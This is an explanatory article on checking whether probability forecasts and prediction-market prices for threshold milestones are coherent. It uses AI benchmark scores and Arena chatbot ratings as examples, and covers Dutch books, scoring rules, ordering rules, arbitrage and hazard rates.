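# Coherence checks for probability forecasts of threshold-crossing milestones

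## What a threshold forecast says and what coherence demands

A threshold forecast is a probability that some quantity will reach a stated level by a stated date. People make such forecasts about share prices, river heights and, more and more, the test scores of AI systems, and they often make several about the same quantity. Take Humanity's Last Exam, a test for AI models with 2,500 academic questions on more than a hundred subjects, and suppose that a forecaster has to give a probability for each of these milestones:

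- some model scores at least 90% by 30 June 2027;
- some model scores at least 80% by 31 December 2027.

The forecaster gives a 30% probability that a model will score at least 90% by June, and a 20% probability that one will score at least 80% by December. These forecasts are inconsistent, which we can tell before either date arrives. Any model that scores 90% by June has also passed 80% by December, so the December milestone must be at least as probable as the June one.

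A reader can spot this without knowing anything about AI by checking carefully what each question covers. The wording matters a lot because three kinds of question that look alike in a headline concern different events.

### Three forms of the question

A reach question is about whether the quantity gets to level L at any time up to the deadline T. For example, a contract on Kalshi, an exchange for trading contracts on future events, pays if any language model scores at least 60% on Humanity's Last Exam before 31 December 2026. The market closes early if a model reaches 60%, according to the summary of its terms in Octagon AI's *Highest score on Humanity's Last Exam before Dec 31, 2026?* (2026). Early closing makes sense only for a reach question, since nothing after the crossing can change the answer.

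An end-of-period question is about the quantity's value on date T itself. In Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026), forecasters on a public site predict the top score on the same exam as the Center for AI Safety, one of its makers, reports it at about 5 p.m. Eastern time that day. A score that appeared on the Center's dashboard in October and vanished in November would not count. Such reversals matter constantly for prices but will seldom matter for a best score to date, though a correction to the exam or the removal of a model could lower it. Bocconi Students Investment Club's *Well, CAN THEY PREDICT?* (2025), a study of Kalshi's cryptocurrency markets, explains that a contract that pays if Bitcoin is above $100,000 at the close on a given date behaves like a European digital option, while one that pays as soon as the price touches a barrier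 behaves like a one-touch option.

The remaining form is about when the quantity first reaches L, and the answer is a date, or a spread of probability over dates. An example from the play-money betting site Manifold, Manifold's *Before what year will AI achieve 85% or higher score*, shows how easily people can misread one form as another. In April 2025 the prices stood at 26% for 1 January 2026, 27% for 1 January 2027, and then 16%, 15%, 8% and 8% for the first days of 2028, 2029, 2030 and 2035. Anyone who takes the title literally will read each price as the chance that a model gets there before the date, and will conclude that the traders thought it likelier before 2027 than before 2028, which is impossible. But the six prices sum to 100%. Each answer must therefore cover only the stretch since the previous date, and on that reading the prices are in order. Adding them up turns them into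 answers to reach questions: 26% before 2026, 53% before 2027, 69% before 2028, and so on up to 100% before 2035. (The last figure is odd in its own way, as it leaves nothing for later dates or for never.)

### The running maximum and the first-crossing time

That addition works because of a simple identity. Write X(t) for the value of the quantity at time t. The running maximum M(T) is the highest value that X has taken up to time T. The first-crossing time τ(L) is the first moment at which X is at or above L, and it counts as infinite if that moment never comes. Then

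M(T) ≥ L exactly when τ(L) ≤ T.

If the highest value of X up to T is at least L, then X was at or above L at some moment no later than T, so it first reached L at or before T. Conversely, if X first reached L at or before T, then its highest value up to T is at least L. The two statements describe the same event, so a forecaster who gives them different probabilities contradicts themselves.

Suppose the leading model's rating on a public leaderboard is 1480 in January, 1510 in March and 1490 in June, and the threshold is 1500. The running maximum up to June is 1510 and the first-crossing time is March, so the reach question for June resolves yes by either measure. The end-of-period question for June resolves no, because the rating is then 1490. A quantity that is above a threshold on the final date must have reached it by then, but the converse is guaranteed only if the quantity cannot fall.

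The identity lets a reader convert between forecasts stated in different forms. Metaculus, another forecasting site, asked for predictions of the top score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, in *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024). The unknown is a running maximum, and the 15 forecasters gave a whole distribution for it, with quartiles of about 52, 66 and 78.5. The crowd therefore gave a 75% probability to reaching 52, 50% to reaching 66 and 25% to reaching 78.5. A distribution over the running maximum gives the reach probability for every level at one deadline, while a distribution over the first-crossing time gives it for every deadline at one level.

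### Coherence

The word "coherent" comes from the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who in 1937 built a theory of personal probability on the prices of simple contracts. In Skyrms's *Coherence*, your probability for p is the value to you, in pounds of gold, of a contract that pays one pound if p is true and nothing otherwise. Your probabilities are coherent if no one can make a Dutch book against you, which means buying from you and selling to you a finite set of such contracts, each at your own price, so that you lose whatever happens.

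Later writers usually define coherence without a bettor. *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) defines a list of probabilities for a list of events as coherent if a single probability distribution assigns each event its listed probability. Both definitions count the same lists as coherent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, the Dutch book theorem is that numbers that violate the axioms of probability always allow a book. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved a converse in 1955, that numbers that obey the axioms never allow a book, at least with finitely many bets.

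There are three possible futures for the two exam milestones: neither happens, only the December one happens, or both happen. (The June one can't happen alone.) These futures have probabilities a, b and c, which must be zero or more and sum to 1. The June milestone then has probability c and the December one has probability b + c, so the difference is b. For the forecaster who put 30% on June and 20% on December, b would have to be −10%. Probabilities can't be negative, so no distribution fits that forecast.

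Coherence applies to the forecasts that one person holds at one time. If two different forecasters had given the 30% and the 20%, they would disagree, but neither would have made a logical error. The check also requires that one event actually imply the other. A model's score with web search does not settle a question about scores without it. Even questions that name the same benchmark may refer to different versions of it. The background text on Manifold describes an exam of 3,000 questions, while the text on Good Judgment Open describes one of 2,500.

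### The Dutch book

Suppose each contract pays $100 if its milestone happens. At the forecaster's stated probabilities, $30 is a fair price for the June contract and $20 is a fair price for the December contract, whether the forecaster is buying or selling. A bettor can sell the forecaster the June contract for $30 and buy the December contract back for $20, which leaves the forecaster $10 down before anything has happened.

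| What happens | June contract pays the forecaster | December contract costs the forecaster | Net result, with the $10 already paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither milestone | $0 | $0 | −$10 |
| December milestone only | $0 | $100 | −$110 |
| Both milestones | $100 | $100 | −$10 |

The forecaster loses at least $10 in every row. Each bet looked fair by the forecaster's own probabilities, and the bettor needed no opinion about AI.

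Critics have questioned for decades what this argument proves about someone who publishes probabilities but never bets, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects their objections. The forecaster can refuse the bets, and a bettor who took the opposite side of each one would give the forecaster a sure gain. Money is also an imperfect measure of value. For example, a person with four dollars who needs two for the bus may sensibly accept either of two $2 bets but not both. The most serious objection is that betting odds need not match beliefs. Someone who knows that a mathematical claim is either provable or refutable, but not which, may be half confident in it and still know that even odds are not fair.

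The usual reply goes back to Frank Ramsey, who sketched the argument in 1926. On this reading the sure loss is a symptom, and the illness is that the person values things inconsistently. The December contract pays in every case in which the June contract pays, yet the forecaster prices it $10 lower, and that is a fault whether or not anyone turns up to exploit it. Christensen makes the comparison with ordinary logic at the start of *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized* (1996). To believe P while disbelieving "P or Q" is plainly irrational, and believing P more strongly than "P or Q" looks like the same mistake in degrees. (Here P is the June milestone, and "P or Q" is the December one.)

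The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this reply still ties beliefs to the valuation of bets and assumes that the values of separate bets add up. It concludes that the argument shows a defect of evaluation if those idealisations are granted. It also finds it hard to call people irrational for missing a subtle logical truth. That seems right in general, but it does little to excuse a forecaster with a list of thresholds. The exam milestones are hardly more subtle than the elementary example in Pettigrew's book *Dutch Book Arguments*, which is that nobody should be more confident that a person is taller than six feet than that the same person is taller than five.

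Another argument for coherence doesn't involve bets, and it is arguably the better one for published forecasts. Forecasting sites commonly grade people with a scoring rule, a formula that turns a probability and an outcome into a penalty. The best-known rule takes the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. This rule is proper, meaning that forecasters minimise their expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe. For example, a forecaster who believes 60% expects a penalty of 0.24 from saying 60% and 0.2425 from saying 65%. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved that under any continuous proper rule, for every incoherent forecast there is a coherent one with a lower total penalty in every possible outcome. No forecast has a lower total penalty than a coherent one in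 every possible outcome.

For the pair 30% and 20%, one such rival gives 25% to both milestones. Under the squared rule, the original pair's total penalty is 0.13 if neither milestone happens, 0.73 if only the December one does and 1.13 if both do. The rival's penalties are 0.125, 0.625 and 1.125. The rival is guaranteed a lower total, but not a lower penalty on each question (if neither milestone happens, 20% was a better answer to the December question than 25%). A forecaster whom a site grades on both questions is still certain to lose points compared with the rival, and can't avoid the loss by refusing to bet.

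### Coherent is not the same as accurate

A coherent forecast can still be a very bad one. Consider a forecaster who answers 50% to every reach question on a benchmark, whatever the level and the deadline. The answers are coherent, because one distribution produces them all: half the probability goes to a future in which the highest level falls before the earliest deadline, and half to a future in which even the lowest level stands until the latest. No Dutch book is possible. Nor are the answers any use, since they do not separate a score that a model will probably reach next month from one that may take a decade. (The habit fails even as logic when the outcomes exclude one another. At 50% each, "first reached in 2027", "first reached in 2028" and "first reached in 2029" sum to 150%.)

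Accuracy is how close a forecast came to what happened, so it can't be measured until the outcomes are known. In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the research group Epoch AI compared survey forecasts of benchmark scores with the results and found the median forecast mostly on target for five benchmarks related to AI research and development. Anyone could have checked the same forecasts for coherence on the day the survey closed, before the results were known.

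Calibration is different from coherence. *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (Seidenfeld, 1985, online 2022) describes it as a match between announced probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, half of the events given a 50% probability occur, as do 70% of those given 70%. A forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated if half of the events happen to occur. A forecaster with hundreds of well-calibrated answers may still have one pair in the wrong order, and comparing the answers with observed frequencies would not reveal it.

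Coherent forecasts can still be implausible. Suppose the forecaster revises the answers to 30% for each milestone. The gap b is now zero, so the numbers pass, but they imply that if any model scores 80% by the end of 2027, some model will certainly have scored 90% by the end of June. That would be reasonable only in unusual circumstances, such as when a laboratory has a much stronger system ready for the spring and nothing else could get near 80%. A reach probability that rises from 5% at the end of May to 60% at the end of June is also coherent, but it looks careless unless the forecaster has a good reason for it, such as knowing of a release in June.

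Criticizing such numbers requires facts or assumptions from outside the forecast, such as how far scores usually move in a month. These assumptions can flatly contradict the numbers, but the forecaster can then keep the numbers and give up the assumption. Forecasts of 30% for the June milestone and 20% for the December one contradict each other without any outside assumption, so at least one of them has to change.

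## Ordering across levels and deadlines

The two exam milestones allowed only one comparison, but forecasters often give probabilities for many levels of a quantity at several deadlines. The same reasoning applies throughout the resulting reach table. In May 2026, traders on Polymarket, an exchange for contracts on future events, were in effect filling in such a table for the ratings of AI chatbots. The ratings come from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Arena fits a statistical model to the votes and publishes a rating for each chatbot, much as chess federations rate players.

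Each contract pays $1 if any model's rating reaches a stated level by a stated date. The table below gives the mid-May prices, read as probabilities, from Polymarket's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by June 30?* and the matching listings for September 30 and December 31. A dash means the listing had no contract at that level.

| Level | By 30 June | By 30 September | By 31 December |
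|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | – | – | 100% |
| 1510 | 49% | 78% | – |
| 1520 | 20% | 49% | – |
| 1530 | 13% | 34% | – |
| 1540 | – | 27% | – |
| 1550 | – | 15% | 32% |
| 1600 | – | – | 19% |
| 1650 | – | – | 11% |
| 1700 | – | – | 10% |

Each price belongs to a separate contract with its own buyers and sellers, so the prices stay consistent with one another only if traders pay attention to how they relate.

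### The rule

Write F(L,T) for the probability that the quantity reaches level L by deadline T. In terms of the running maximum, this is the probability that M(T) ≥ L. In a coherent table:

- F never rises as the level L rises;
- F never falls as the deadline T moves later;
- F is 1 for a level that the quantity has already reached and 0 for a level that it cannot reach.

All of this follows from the principle behind the exam example, that an event cannot be more probable than another event it implies. A maximum of at least 1530 is also at least 1520, so reaching 1530 by September implies reaching 1520 by September. The running maximum never falls, so reaching 1530 by June implies reaching it by September.

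The 1500 level, for example, has already been reached. The leading models had ratings of about 1505 to 1510 in mid-May, and by early June Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?*, which lists the same contracts on another site, showed the 1500 contract as resolved, almost seven months before its deadline. An impossible level, such as a score of 105% on an exam, has a probability of zero, but Arena ratings have no fixed ceiling, so no level in this table must have a probability of zero on logical grounds alone.

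The rule holds even for a quantity that can fall, because a later drop does not undo a crossing. Arena ratings, for example, can drop. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site began adding several months of older votes to its calculations in May 2026 and warned that scores might shift slightly. For questions about the value at the end of a period, only the ordering across levels holds. A rating of at least 1530 on 30 September is also at least 1520 on that day, but it implies nothing about the rating on 31 December.

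### Which cells constrain each other

If one cell has both a higher level and an earlier deadline than another, reaching the first milestone implies reaching the second, so the first can be no more probable. For example, reaching 1530 by June implies reaching 1510 by September, and the prices of 13% and 78% are consistent with this rule.

If one cell has a lower level and an earlier deadline than another, neither event implies the other. For example, the top rating could climb to 1540 in August and then stall, so that 1540 by September happens but 1550 by December doesn't. It could also stay near 1510 until November, when a new model enters at 1560, and then only the December event happens. A forecaster may therefore give either event the higher probability. Polymarket's traders put 1550 by December at 32%, which is above their 27% for 1540 by September but below their 49% for 1520 by September.

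In a table like the one above, where levels increase down the page and deadlines get later from left to right, each probability must be at least as large as any entry below it, to its left, or both, and no larger than any entry above it, to its right, or both. The ordering doesn't determine how it compares with entries up and to the left or down and to the right.

Leaving out the 1500 contract, the table has 12 prices and so 66 pairs of prices. Only 26 of these pairs are comparable. Checking them takes 13 comparisons between neighbours, because if A implies B and B implies C, the pair A and C needs no check of its own. Down the columns, the June prices run 49, 20, 13, the September prices 78, 49, 34, 27, 15, and the December prices 32, 19, 11, 10. None rises. Along the rows, 1510 goes from 49 to 78, 1520 from 20 to 49, 1530 from 13 to 34, and 1550 from 15 to 32. None falls, so all 26 pairs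 pass. (In a table with more awkward gaps, two cells on a diagonal may have no filled neighbour between them, and then they need a direct comparison.)

The forecasts pass the ordering check by the smallest margin at 1650 and 1700 by December, with probabilities of 11% and 10%. A gap of one percentage point between levels 50 points apart is coherent, but it has odd implications for what should happen once a model reaches 1650, as the next section shows.

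### Filling in the blanks

The same rule bounds the probabilities that the traders left out. Reaching 1520 by September implies reaching it by December, so anyone who accepts the 49% for September must give at least 49% to December. In general, if a milestone has no forecast, its probability must be at least as high as that of any milestone that implies it and no higher than that of any milestone it implies.

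| Blank cell | Lowest coherent value | Highest coherent value | What sets the tighter bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1510 by December | 78% | 100% | 1510 by September |
| 1520 by December | 49% | 100% | 1520 by September |
| 1530 by December | 34% | 100% | 1530 by September |
| 1540 by December | 32% | 100% | 1550 by December |
| 1600 by September | 0% | 15% | 1550 by September |
| 1540, 1550 or 1600 by June | 0% | 13% | 1530 by June |
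| 1650 by June or September | 0% | 11% | 1650 by December |
| 1700 by June or September | 0% | 10% | 1700 by December |

The probability of a model reaching 1540 by December must be at least 32%, the figure for 1550 by December in the same column, because any model that reaches 1550 has passed 1540. Checking only the row for 1540 would give a weaker lower bound of 27%, from the September contract.

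These ranges apply to one blank at a time. A forecaster who fills in several must also keep the new numbers in order. For example, 80% for 1510 by December and 90% for 1520 by December would be incoherent, even though each lies within its own range. Giving every blank its lowest allowed value always produces a coherent set of forecasts.

### Why nothing else is incoherent

As shown above, every coherent table obeys the ordering rule. The converse is also true. For any table that obeys the rule, we can construct a probability distribution over futures that produces exactly the numbers in the table.

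Take a table with every cell filled, and draw one number U uniformly at random between 0 and 1. At each deadline T, let m(T) be the highest level in the table whose probability of being reached by T is at least U. If no level qualifies, let m(T) be some value below the lowest level. Let the quantity equal m(T) at each deadline and stay constant between deadlines.

This path reaches each level L by each deadline T with probability F(L,T). Since F never rises with the level, the levels with F(L,T) ≥ U run without gaps from the lowest level upwards, so m(T) is at least L exactly when U is at most F(L,T). Because U is uniform, this happens with probability F(L,T), for example 34% of the time when F(L,T) is 34%.

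The path also never goes down. Since F never falls as the deadline moves later, a level that qualifies in June still qualifies in September, and the highest qualifying level in September is at least as high as the one in June. A path that never goes down is its own running maximum. The construction therefore gives a possible history for every value of U, and across all values of U those histories have the reach probabilities in the table. (In statistical language, m(T) is a quantile of the running maximum, and the proof uses the same quantile at every date.)

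With the Arena prices, and each blank at its lowest allowed value, three draws of U give these histories:

| U | Top level reached by June | By September | By December |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | below 1510 | 1510 | 1510 |
| 0.25 | 1510 | 1540 | 1550 |
| 0.05 | 1530 | 1550 | 1700 |

These histories are unrealistic as forecasts of AI progress, because one random number fixes the whole future and the history with the fastest start always has the fastest finish. But coherence requires only that some distribution fit the numbers in the table. Usually many do, and they can give different probabilities for events that the table doesn't determine. For example, the chance that some model reaches 1540 by September and some model reaches 1550 by December is 27% under this construction, but as low as 15% under other distributions that fit the same table.

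Without further assumptions, the only valid objection to a reach table alone is therefore that it breaks the ordering rule. The rule allows a sudden drop between two levels, a long flat stretch, or a leap between two deadlines. It also constrains individual numbers only loosely. If the 32% for 1550 by December were missing, the remaining prices would allow any value from 19% to 100%. The more specific criticisms in later sections all require something more, such as end-of-period probabilities or an assumption about how the quantity moves.

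### Checking that the questions match

Whether one event implies the other depends on the contracts' terms. The Arena contracts pay if a model "reaches at least the specified Arena Score" by the deadline, which describes a reach question. But the June and September terms also cover the case where the leaderboard is unavailable "at check time", which could mean that the score is checked only once, on the final day. Under that reading, the probabilities in each column would still have to be ordered by score, but those in each row would not have to be ordered by deadline. The early resolution of the 1500 contract is good evidence that traders were dealing with reach questions, at least for the December list.

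If a contract counts only what happens after it opens, a later deadline guarantees an equal or higher probability only if the longer window contains the shorter one. That condition holds here because the December list opened on 2 January, and the June and September lists opened within two minutes of each other on 2 April.

All three lists also use the rating with "style control" off. LMSYS (2024), which introduced style control on the leaderboard, describes it as an adjustment for presentation features such as an answer's length and its use of headers, bold text and lists. A model can reach 1520 on either the adjusted or the unadjusted rating without reaching it on the other. On 22 November 2026, the default view of Arena (2026) had Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on top at 1527. That figure alone does not justify entering 100% in the 1520 row, because the contracts depend on the rating with style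 control off.

Even the hour of the deadline can matter when the two contracts come from different exchanges. Arena added another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, to its text leaderboard on 30 September, the day of the September deadline. Polymarket's contracts ran until 11:59 p.m. Eastern time. A contract on another exchange that closed at noon that day could have excluded a rating that Polymarket's contracts counted, so reaching 1520 by Polymarket's deadline would not strictly imply reaching 1510 by the noon deadline.

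### Testing a market with bids and asks

Unlike a forecaster's stated probability, a market price doesn't come from a single person, and the traders who set the price of one contract may never look at the next. But anyone can trade both contracts, so when their prices are out of order, a third party may be able to collect the sure profit that was only hypothetical in the exam example.

Whether that is possible depends on the prices at which people will trade. The bid is the highest price any buyer offers, and the ask is the lowest price any seller will accept. Polymarket displays the midpoint between them, or the price of the last trade if the two are more than 10 cents apart. For example, with a bid of 34 cents and an ask of 40 cents, it displays 37%, but a buyer pays 40 cents and a seller receives 34.

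Let A be the harder and earlier event and B the easier and later event that it implies. The market breaks the ordering rule in a way that someone can exploit when

bid on A > ask on B,

with both quotes available at the same moment. The trader sells A at its bid and buys B at its ask. On Polymarket a trader who does not own A can get the same result by buying "No" on A, which costs $1 minus the bid on A. The pair of contracts then pays $1 if neither event happens, $2 if only B happens and $1 if both do. If the bid on A is 45 cents and the ask on B is 41 cents, the pair costs 96 cents and pays at least a dollar. Any fees come out of the 4 cents.

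Displayed prices can be in the wrong order without allowing arbitrage. Suppose that A, the harder event, has a bid of 30 cents and an ask of 40, while B, the easier one, has a bid of 28 and an ask of 38. The midpoints are 35% for A and 33% for B, but a trader who sold A at 30 and bought B at 38 would lose 8 cents if both events happened or neither did. Coherent probabilities also fit within the quotes, such as 34% for each event, or 32% for A and 36% for B.

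Testing pairs is also sufficient for a reach table. If no pair fails, we can assign each cell the highest bid among that cell and all the cells that imply it. These numbers obey the ordering rule. Each is at least the cell's own bid, and none exceeds the cell's own ask, since that would require a failed pair. By the proof above, some distribution produces these numbers. Under that distribution, buying any contract at its ask or selling it at its bid has an expected profit of zero or less, so no combination of trades can guarantee a gain. A blank cell can be treated as a contract with a bid of $0 and an ask of $1.

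The test can be hard to apply from outside the market. By 24 July 2026 Polymarket had added more levels to the December list, including the missing 1520 contract. Orrery's *Will any AI model reach a Chatbot Arena score*, a page on a site that tracks these markets, showed 1520 by December at 64 cents and the easier 1510 by December at 43 cents. These prices appear incoherent by 21 points. The 1520 contract had a gap of 3 cents between bid and ask, so someone was presumably bidding about 62 cents for it. The page does not give the ask for the 1510 contract. If the gap on that contract was 10 cents or less, its ask was at most 48 cents, and the violation was real. If the gap was wide, 43 cents may have been a poor guide to the ask, which could have been 70 cents. Even a real violation would have been worth little, because the whole order book for the 1520 contract held about $514 and people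 had traded only $132 of it since it opened.

The mid-May table calls for some of the same caution. On 18 May, Orrery's *Will any AI model reach 1530 Overall Arena Score by September 30* reported a 20-cent gap between bid and ask, and Orrery's *Will any AI model reach 1540 Overall Arena Score by September 30* reported a 14-cent gap. When the gap is that wide, Polymarket displays the price of the last trade, so the 34% and 27% in the table may come from trades made at different times. They are in the right order, but the wrong order would have been only weak evidence of a mistake.

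Prices that come from midpoints can move without any trading. In two copies of the December list, taken a day apart, 1600 rose from 18% to 19% while the contract's total trading volume stayed at $15,265. The price moved because someone changed an offer. A shift of that size could reverse the order of 1650 and 1700, which were one point apart.

Comparing prices from different days produces much larger false alarms. The price of 1510 by September was 78% in mid-May, and the price of 1510 by December was 43% on 24 July. Traders had lowered their expectations in the more than two months between those dates, while the contract was still open, so the prices do not imply that a model was far more likely to reach 1510 by the earlier deadline. For the same reason, the 49% lower bound on 1520 by December applies only to someone who still holds the mid-May forecast for September.

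Researchers who look for sure profits in these markets therefore check whether the prices they compare were available at the same time. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (2026) uses synchronised price snapshots, so that a trader could plausibly have made both halves of the trade. In *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026) note that a record of past trades does not show which prices and quantities were on offer simultaneously. They instead rebuilt Polymarket's order books, update by update, for sampled hours in April and May 2026, and calculated what a trader would have paid or received after using up the best offers in each contract. Their contracts cover mutually exclusive outcomes rather than rising thresholds, but the measurement problem is the same. Saguillo (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic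 Forest*, uses the term "combinatorial arbitrage" for trades that exploit links between separate markets. A later section discusses how often such opportunities occur.

Even a real violation may last, because collecting the profit can take months. A trader who pays 97 cents in late July for a pair that pays at least a dollar on 31 December earns a guaranteed 3% or so over five months, before fees, and cannot use the money in the meantime unless the prices become consistent sooner. Polymarket lets holders of certain "No" contracts on mutually exclusive outcomes convert them into cash and other contracts before the event resolves. Gebele and colleagues estimate that traders made $1.086 million this way, but only about $32,000 by buying complete sets of outcomes and holding them to the end. The levels in a threshold ladder are not mutually exclusive, since a model that reaches 1520 has also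 reached 1510, so traders cannot use this conversion to profit early from a ladder whose prices are out of order.

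## The steps between thresholds and between dates

The Arena prices pass every ordering check, but they also imply probabilities that aren't listed. Dividing the December price for a higher threshold by the December price for a lower one gives the chance of reaching the higher threshold by then if the lower one is reached. Subtracting the September price from the December price for the same threshold gives the chance of first crossing it between those dates. People often have firmer opinions about these steps than about the prices, so the steps can reveal mistakes that the ordering checks miss.

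### From one level to the next

Suppose that some model has reached level L1 by the deadline T. The probability that some model has also reached the higher level L2 by then is

P(L2 reached by T, given L1 reached by T) = F(L2,T) / F(L1,T).

A conditional probability normally has the chance of both events on top. Reaching L2 implies reaching L1, so here the chance of both is simply the chance of reaching L2. Polymarket's mid-May prices for December give these steps:

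| Step | Calculation | Conditional probability | Chance that the year's best rating ends up in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1550 to 1600 | 19 / 32 | 59% | 13% |
| 1600 to 1650 | 11 / 19 | 58% | 8% |
| 1650 to 1700 | 10 / 11 | 91% | 1% |

The last step is coherent, since 10% is less than 11%, but it is hard to believe. The prices put 1% on a best rating between 1650 and 1700 and 10% on one of 1700 or more, which makes the last step by far the easiest. Yet all three steps cover 50 points, and in the Bradley-Terry model that Arena fits to its votes, a 50-point gap predicts the same win rate anywhere on the scale. Climbing to 1650 from the mid-May top of about 1508 would also take much of the year, and would leave less time for the next 50 points than climbing to 1550 would.

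Nearly equal probabilities for reaching 1650 and 1700 would make sense if the forecaster saw a 10% chance of a breakthrough that carries ratings far past 1700, and almost no chance of reaching 1650 without it. The forecaster would still have to explain why the breakthrough was very unlikely to raise ratings only to about 1680.

Rounding or light trading could also explain this. If the displayed prices are rounded to whole points, the true step could be anywhere from 83% to 100%, while the first step could only be between 57% and 62%. Rounding changes a ratio more when the probabilities are small. Trading was also light. On 18 May, Orrery showed no trading in the 1650 contract over the previous day and no change in its price for a week.

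Steps can also change when nobody trades. The mid-May prices for September, 34% for 1530 and 27% for 1540, give a step of 79%. A day later Polymarket displayed 30% and 28%, which give a step of 93%, although the total volume on both contracts was the same to the dollar. By early June the December prices in Accrue's *Chatbot Arena how high will AI score by December 31* were 26.5%, 13%, 10.5% and 8.5%, so the three steps were 49%, 81% and 81%. The strange 91% step was gone, and the sudden rise now came one step earlier.

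### From one date to the next

For a single level with deadlines T1 and T2, write F1 and F2 for the two reach probabilities. Then

P(reached between T1 and T2, given not reached by T1) = (F2 − F1) / (1 − F1).

The forecast probability that a model would reach 1550 was 15% by the end of September and 32% by the end of December. The formula gives 0.17 / 0.85, or 20%. The two forecasts therefore imply that if no model reaches 1550 by the end of September, there is a 20% chance that one will by the end of December.

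If September ends without a crossing and the forecaster has learned nothing else, the December forecast should have fallen from 32% to the same 20%. *Updating on the passage of time and conditional prediction*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the general point that a rational forecast that something will happen by a fixed date declines while the thing fails to happen. Real forecasters also learn other things. In early June the price of 1550 by December was down to 26.5%, when the passage of time alone would have brought it to about 30%.

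A 15% chance over four and a half months and a 20% chance over three months are awkward to compare. A hazard rate puts them on the same scale. If the rate r stays constant over a period of length t, the chance P of a crossing in that period satisfies

P = 1 − exp(−rt), or equivalently r = −ln(1 − P) / t.

Health economists use this pair of formulas all the time; *Cost-Utility Analysis of Venous Thromboembolism Prophylaxis Strategies*, a study of ways to prevent blood clots after joint replacement, uses them to turn two-year risks into yearly ones. For 1550 they give −ln(0.85) / 4.5, or about 3.6% a month, up to the end of September, and −ln(0.80) / 3, or about 7.4% a month, after it. The levels with both June and September contracts allow the same calculation:

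| Level | Mid-May to June | July to September | October to December |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1510 | 45% a month | 28% a month | – |
| 1520 | 15% | 15% | – |
| 1530 | 9% | 9% | – |
| 1550 | 3.6% (no June contract, so one average) | 3.6% | 7.4% |

(A rate is not quite a probability. At a rate of 45% a month, the chance of a crossing within one month is 36%, because the rate applies at each moment only if no crossing has happened yet.)

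The rates for 1520 and 1530 hardly change, while the rate for 1550 doubles in October. Release schedules could justify this difference. Laboratories launch models in bunches, and a trader who expected the strongest ones in the autumn should assign more of the hazard to those months. Arrivals can be uneven. According to Arena's log, the text leaderboard gained no new model between 10 and 27 July 2026, and then five on 25 September alone. Traders could not have known those dates in May, though, and would have needed some hint of them then to justify the higher October rate.

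Distance from the threshold is another good reason for the hazard to change over time. The leader was about 40 points short of 1550 in mid-May. If closing that gap takes several releases, the hazard starts low and grows as ratings approach 1550. For a level just above the leader, the hazard can fall over time. If weeks pass and no model has gained the last couple of points needed to reach 1510, perhaps the laboratories are finding it harder than traders supposed.

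Thin trading could easily produce the doubling, but would not justify it. If the September price had been 20% instead of 15%, the two rates would have been nearly equal, at 5.0% and 5.4% a month. An error of five points is quite possible in this market. Orrery recorded an 8-point move within an hour on 16 May in the neighbouring 1540 contract, and listed no recent trades for it. It makes sense to check the order book before looking for reasons why the threshold is more likely to be crossed in the autumn.

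### Turning a yearly probability into a monthly one

People who have a 60% probability for a year sometimes divide by twelve and get 5% a month. But twelve months at 5% each give only a 46% chance of at least one crossing, since 1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46. The monthly probability that compounds to 60% is 1 − 0.4^(1/12), or 7.4%. In general, a probability p over a period T becomes

p′ = 1 − (1 − p)^(t/T)

over a period t. A review of research on tooth decay in children, *Progressive health states and transition probabilities in pediatric dental caries*, uses this formula to compare studies that followed patients for different lengths of time. It also spells out the price of doing so, which is to assume that the hazard is constant and that the past makes no difference. When the probabilities are small, simple addition does less harm. In a worked example about tumours in *Hazard and Survival*, a constant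 2% risk of progression each year leaves 82% of patients free of it after ten years, so the total risk is 18% where addition would give 20%.

Assuming a constant hazard can cause much larger errors than the arithmetic does. *In situ breast cancer surgeries in Sweden*, a cost-effectiveness study, uses recurrence rates after mastectomy of about 56 per 1,000 patients a year for the first five years, 27 for the next five and 7 from then until year 30. It converts each period separately. Applying the first rate for all 30 years would predict a recurrence in 82% of patients. Applying the three rates in succession gives 43%, leaving aside deaths from other causes.

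A forecaster who extrapolates a one-year probability for an AI milestone to five years risks an error of the same size, in either direction. The hazard may rise as scores approach the threshold, or it may fall if each year without a crossing suggests that something is blocking progress.

### Crossing the lower level first

Thresholds and dates are linked when a quantity moves continuously. It must pass 1550 before it reaches 1600, and it then needs enough time to rise the other 50 points.

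Splitting the futures by when a model first reaches the lower threshold gives a bound without further assumptions. The mid-May prices imply a 15% chance that a model reaches 1550 by the end of September, and a 17% chance that this first happens between October and December. They also imply a 19% chance that a model reaches 1600 by the end of December. Even if every early crossing of 1550 led to 1600 by then, early crossings would account for only 15 of those 19 points, so at least 4 must come from late crossings. The prices therefore imply that if 1550 is first reached in the last three months of the year, the chance of reaching 1600 by year-end is at least 4/17, or about 24%.

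To go further, write f(s) for the probability density of the first-crossing time of L1, and G(u) for the probability that the quantity, starting from exactly L1, reaches L2 within a further time u. Then

F(L2,T) = ∫₀ᵀ f(s) G(T − s) ds.

The integral multiplies the probability density of first reaching L1 at time s by the probability of reaching the higher threshold in the time left, and adds this up over every possible s. No future is counted twice, because a first crossing happens only once. Physicists rely on this kind of decomposition. *Stochastic instantons and the tail of the inflationary density perturbation* (2025) uses it for a field in the early universe that must pass each intermediate value on its way down, and *On the noise-induced passage through an unstable periodic orbit I* restarts a noisy system at its first crossing of a lower level to find when it crosses an upper one.

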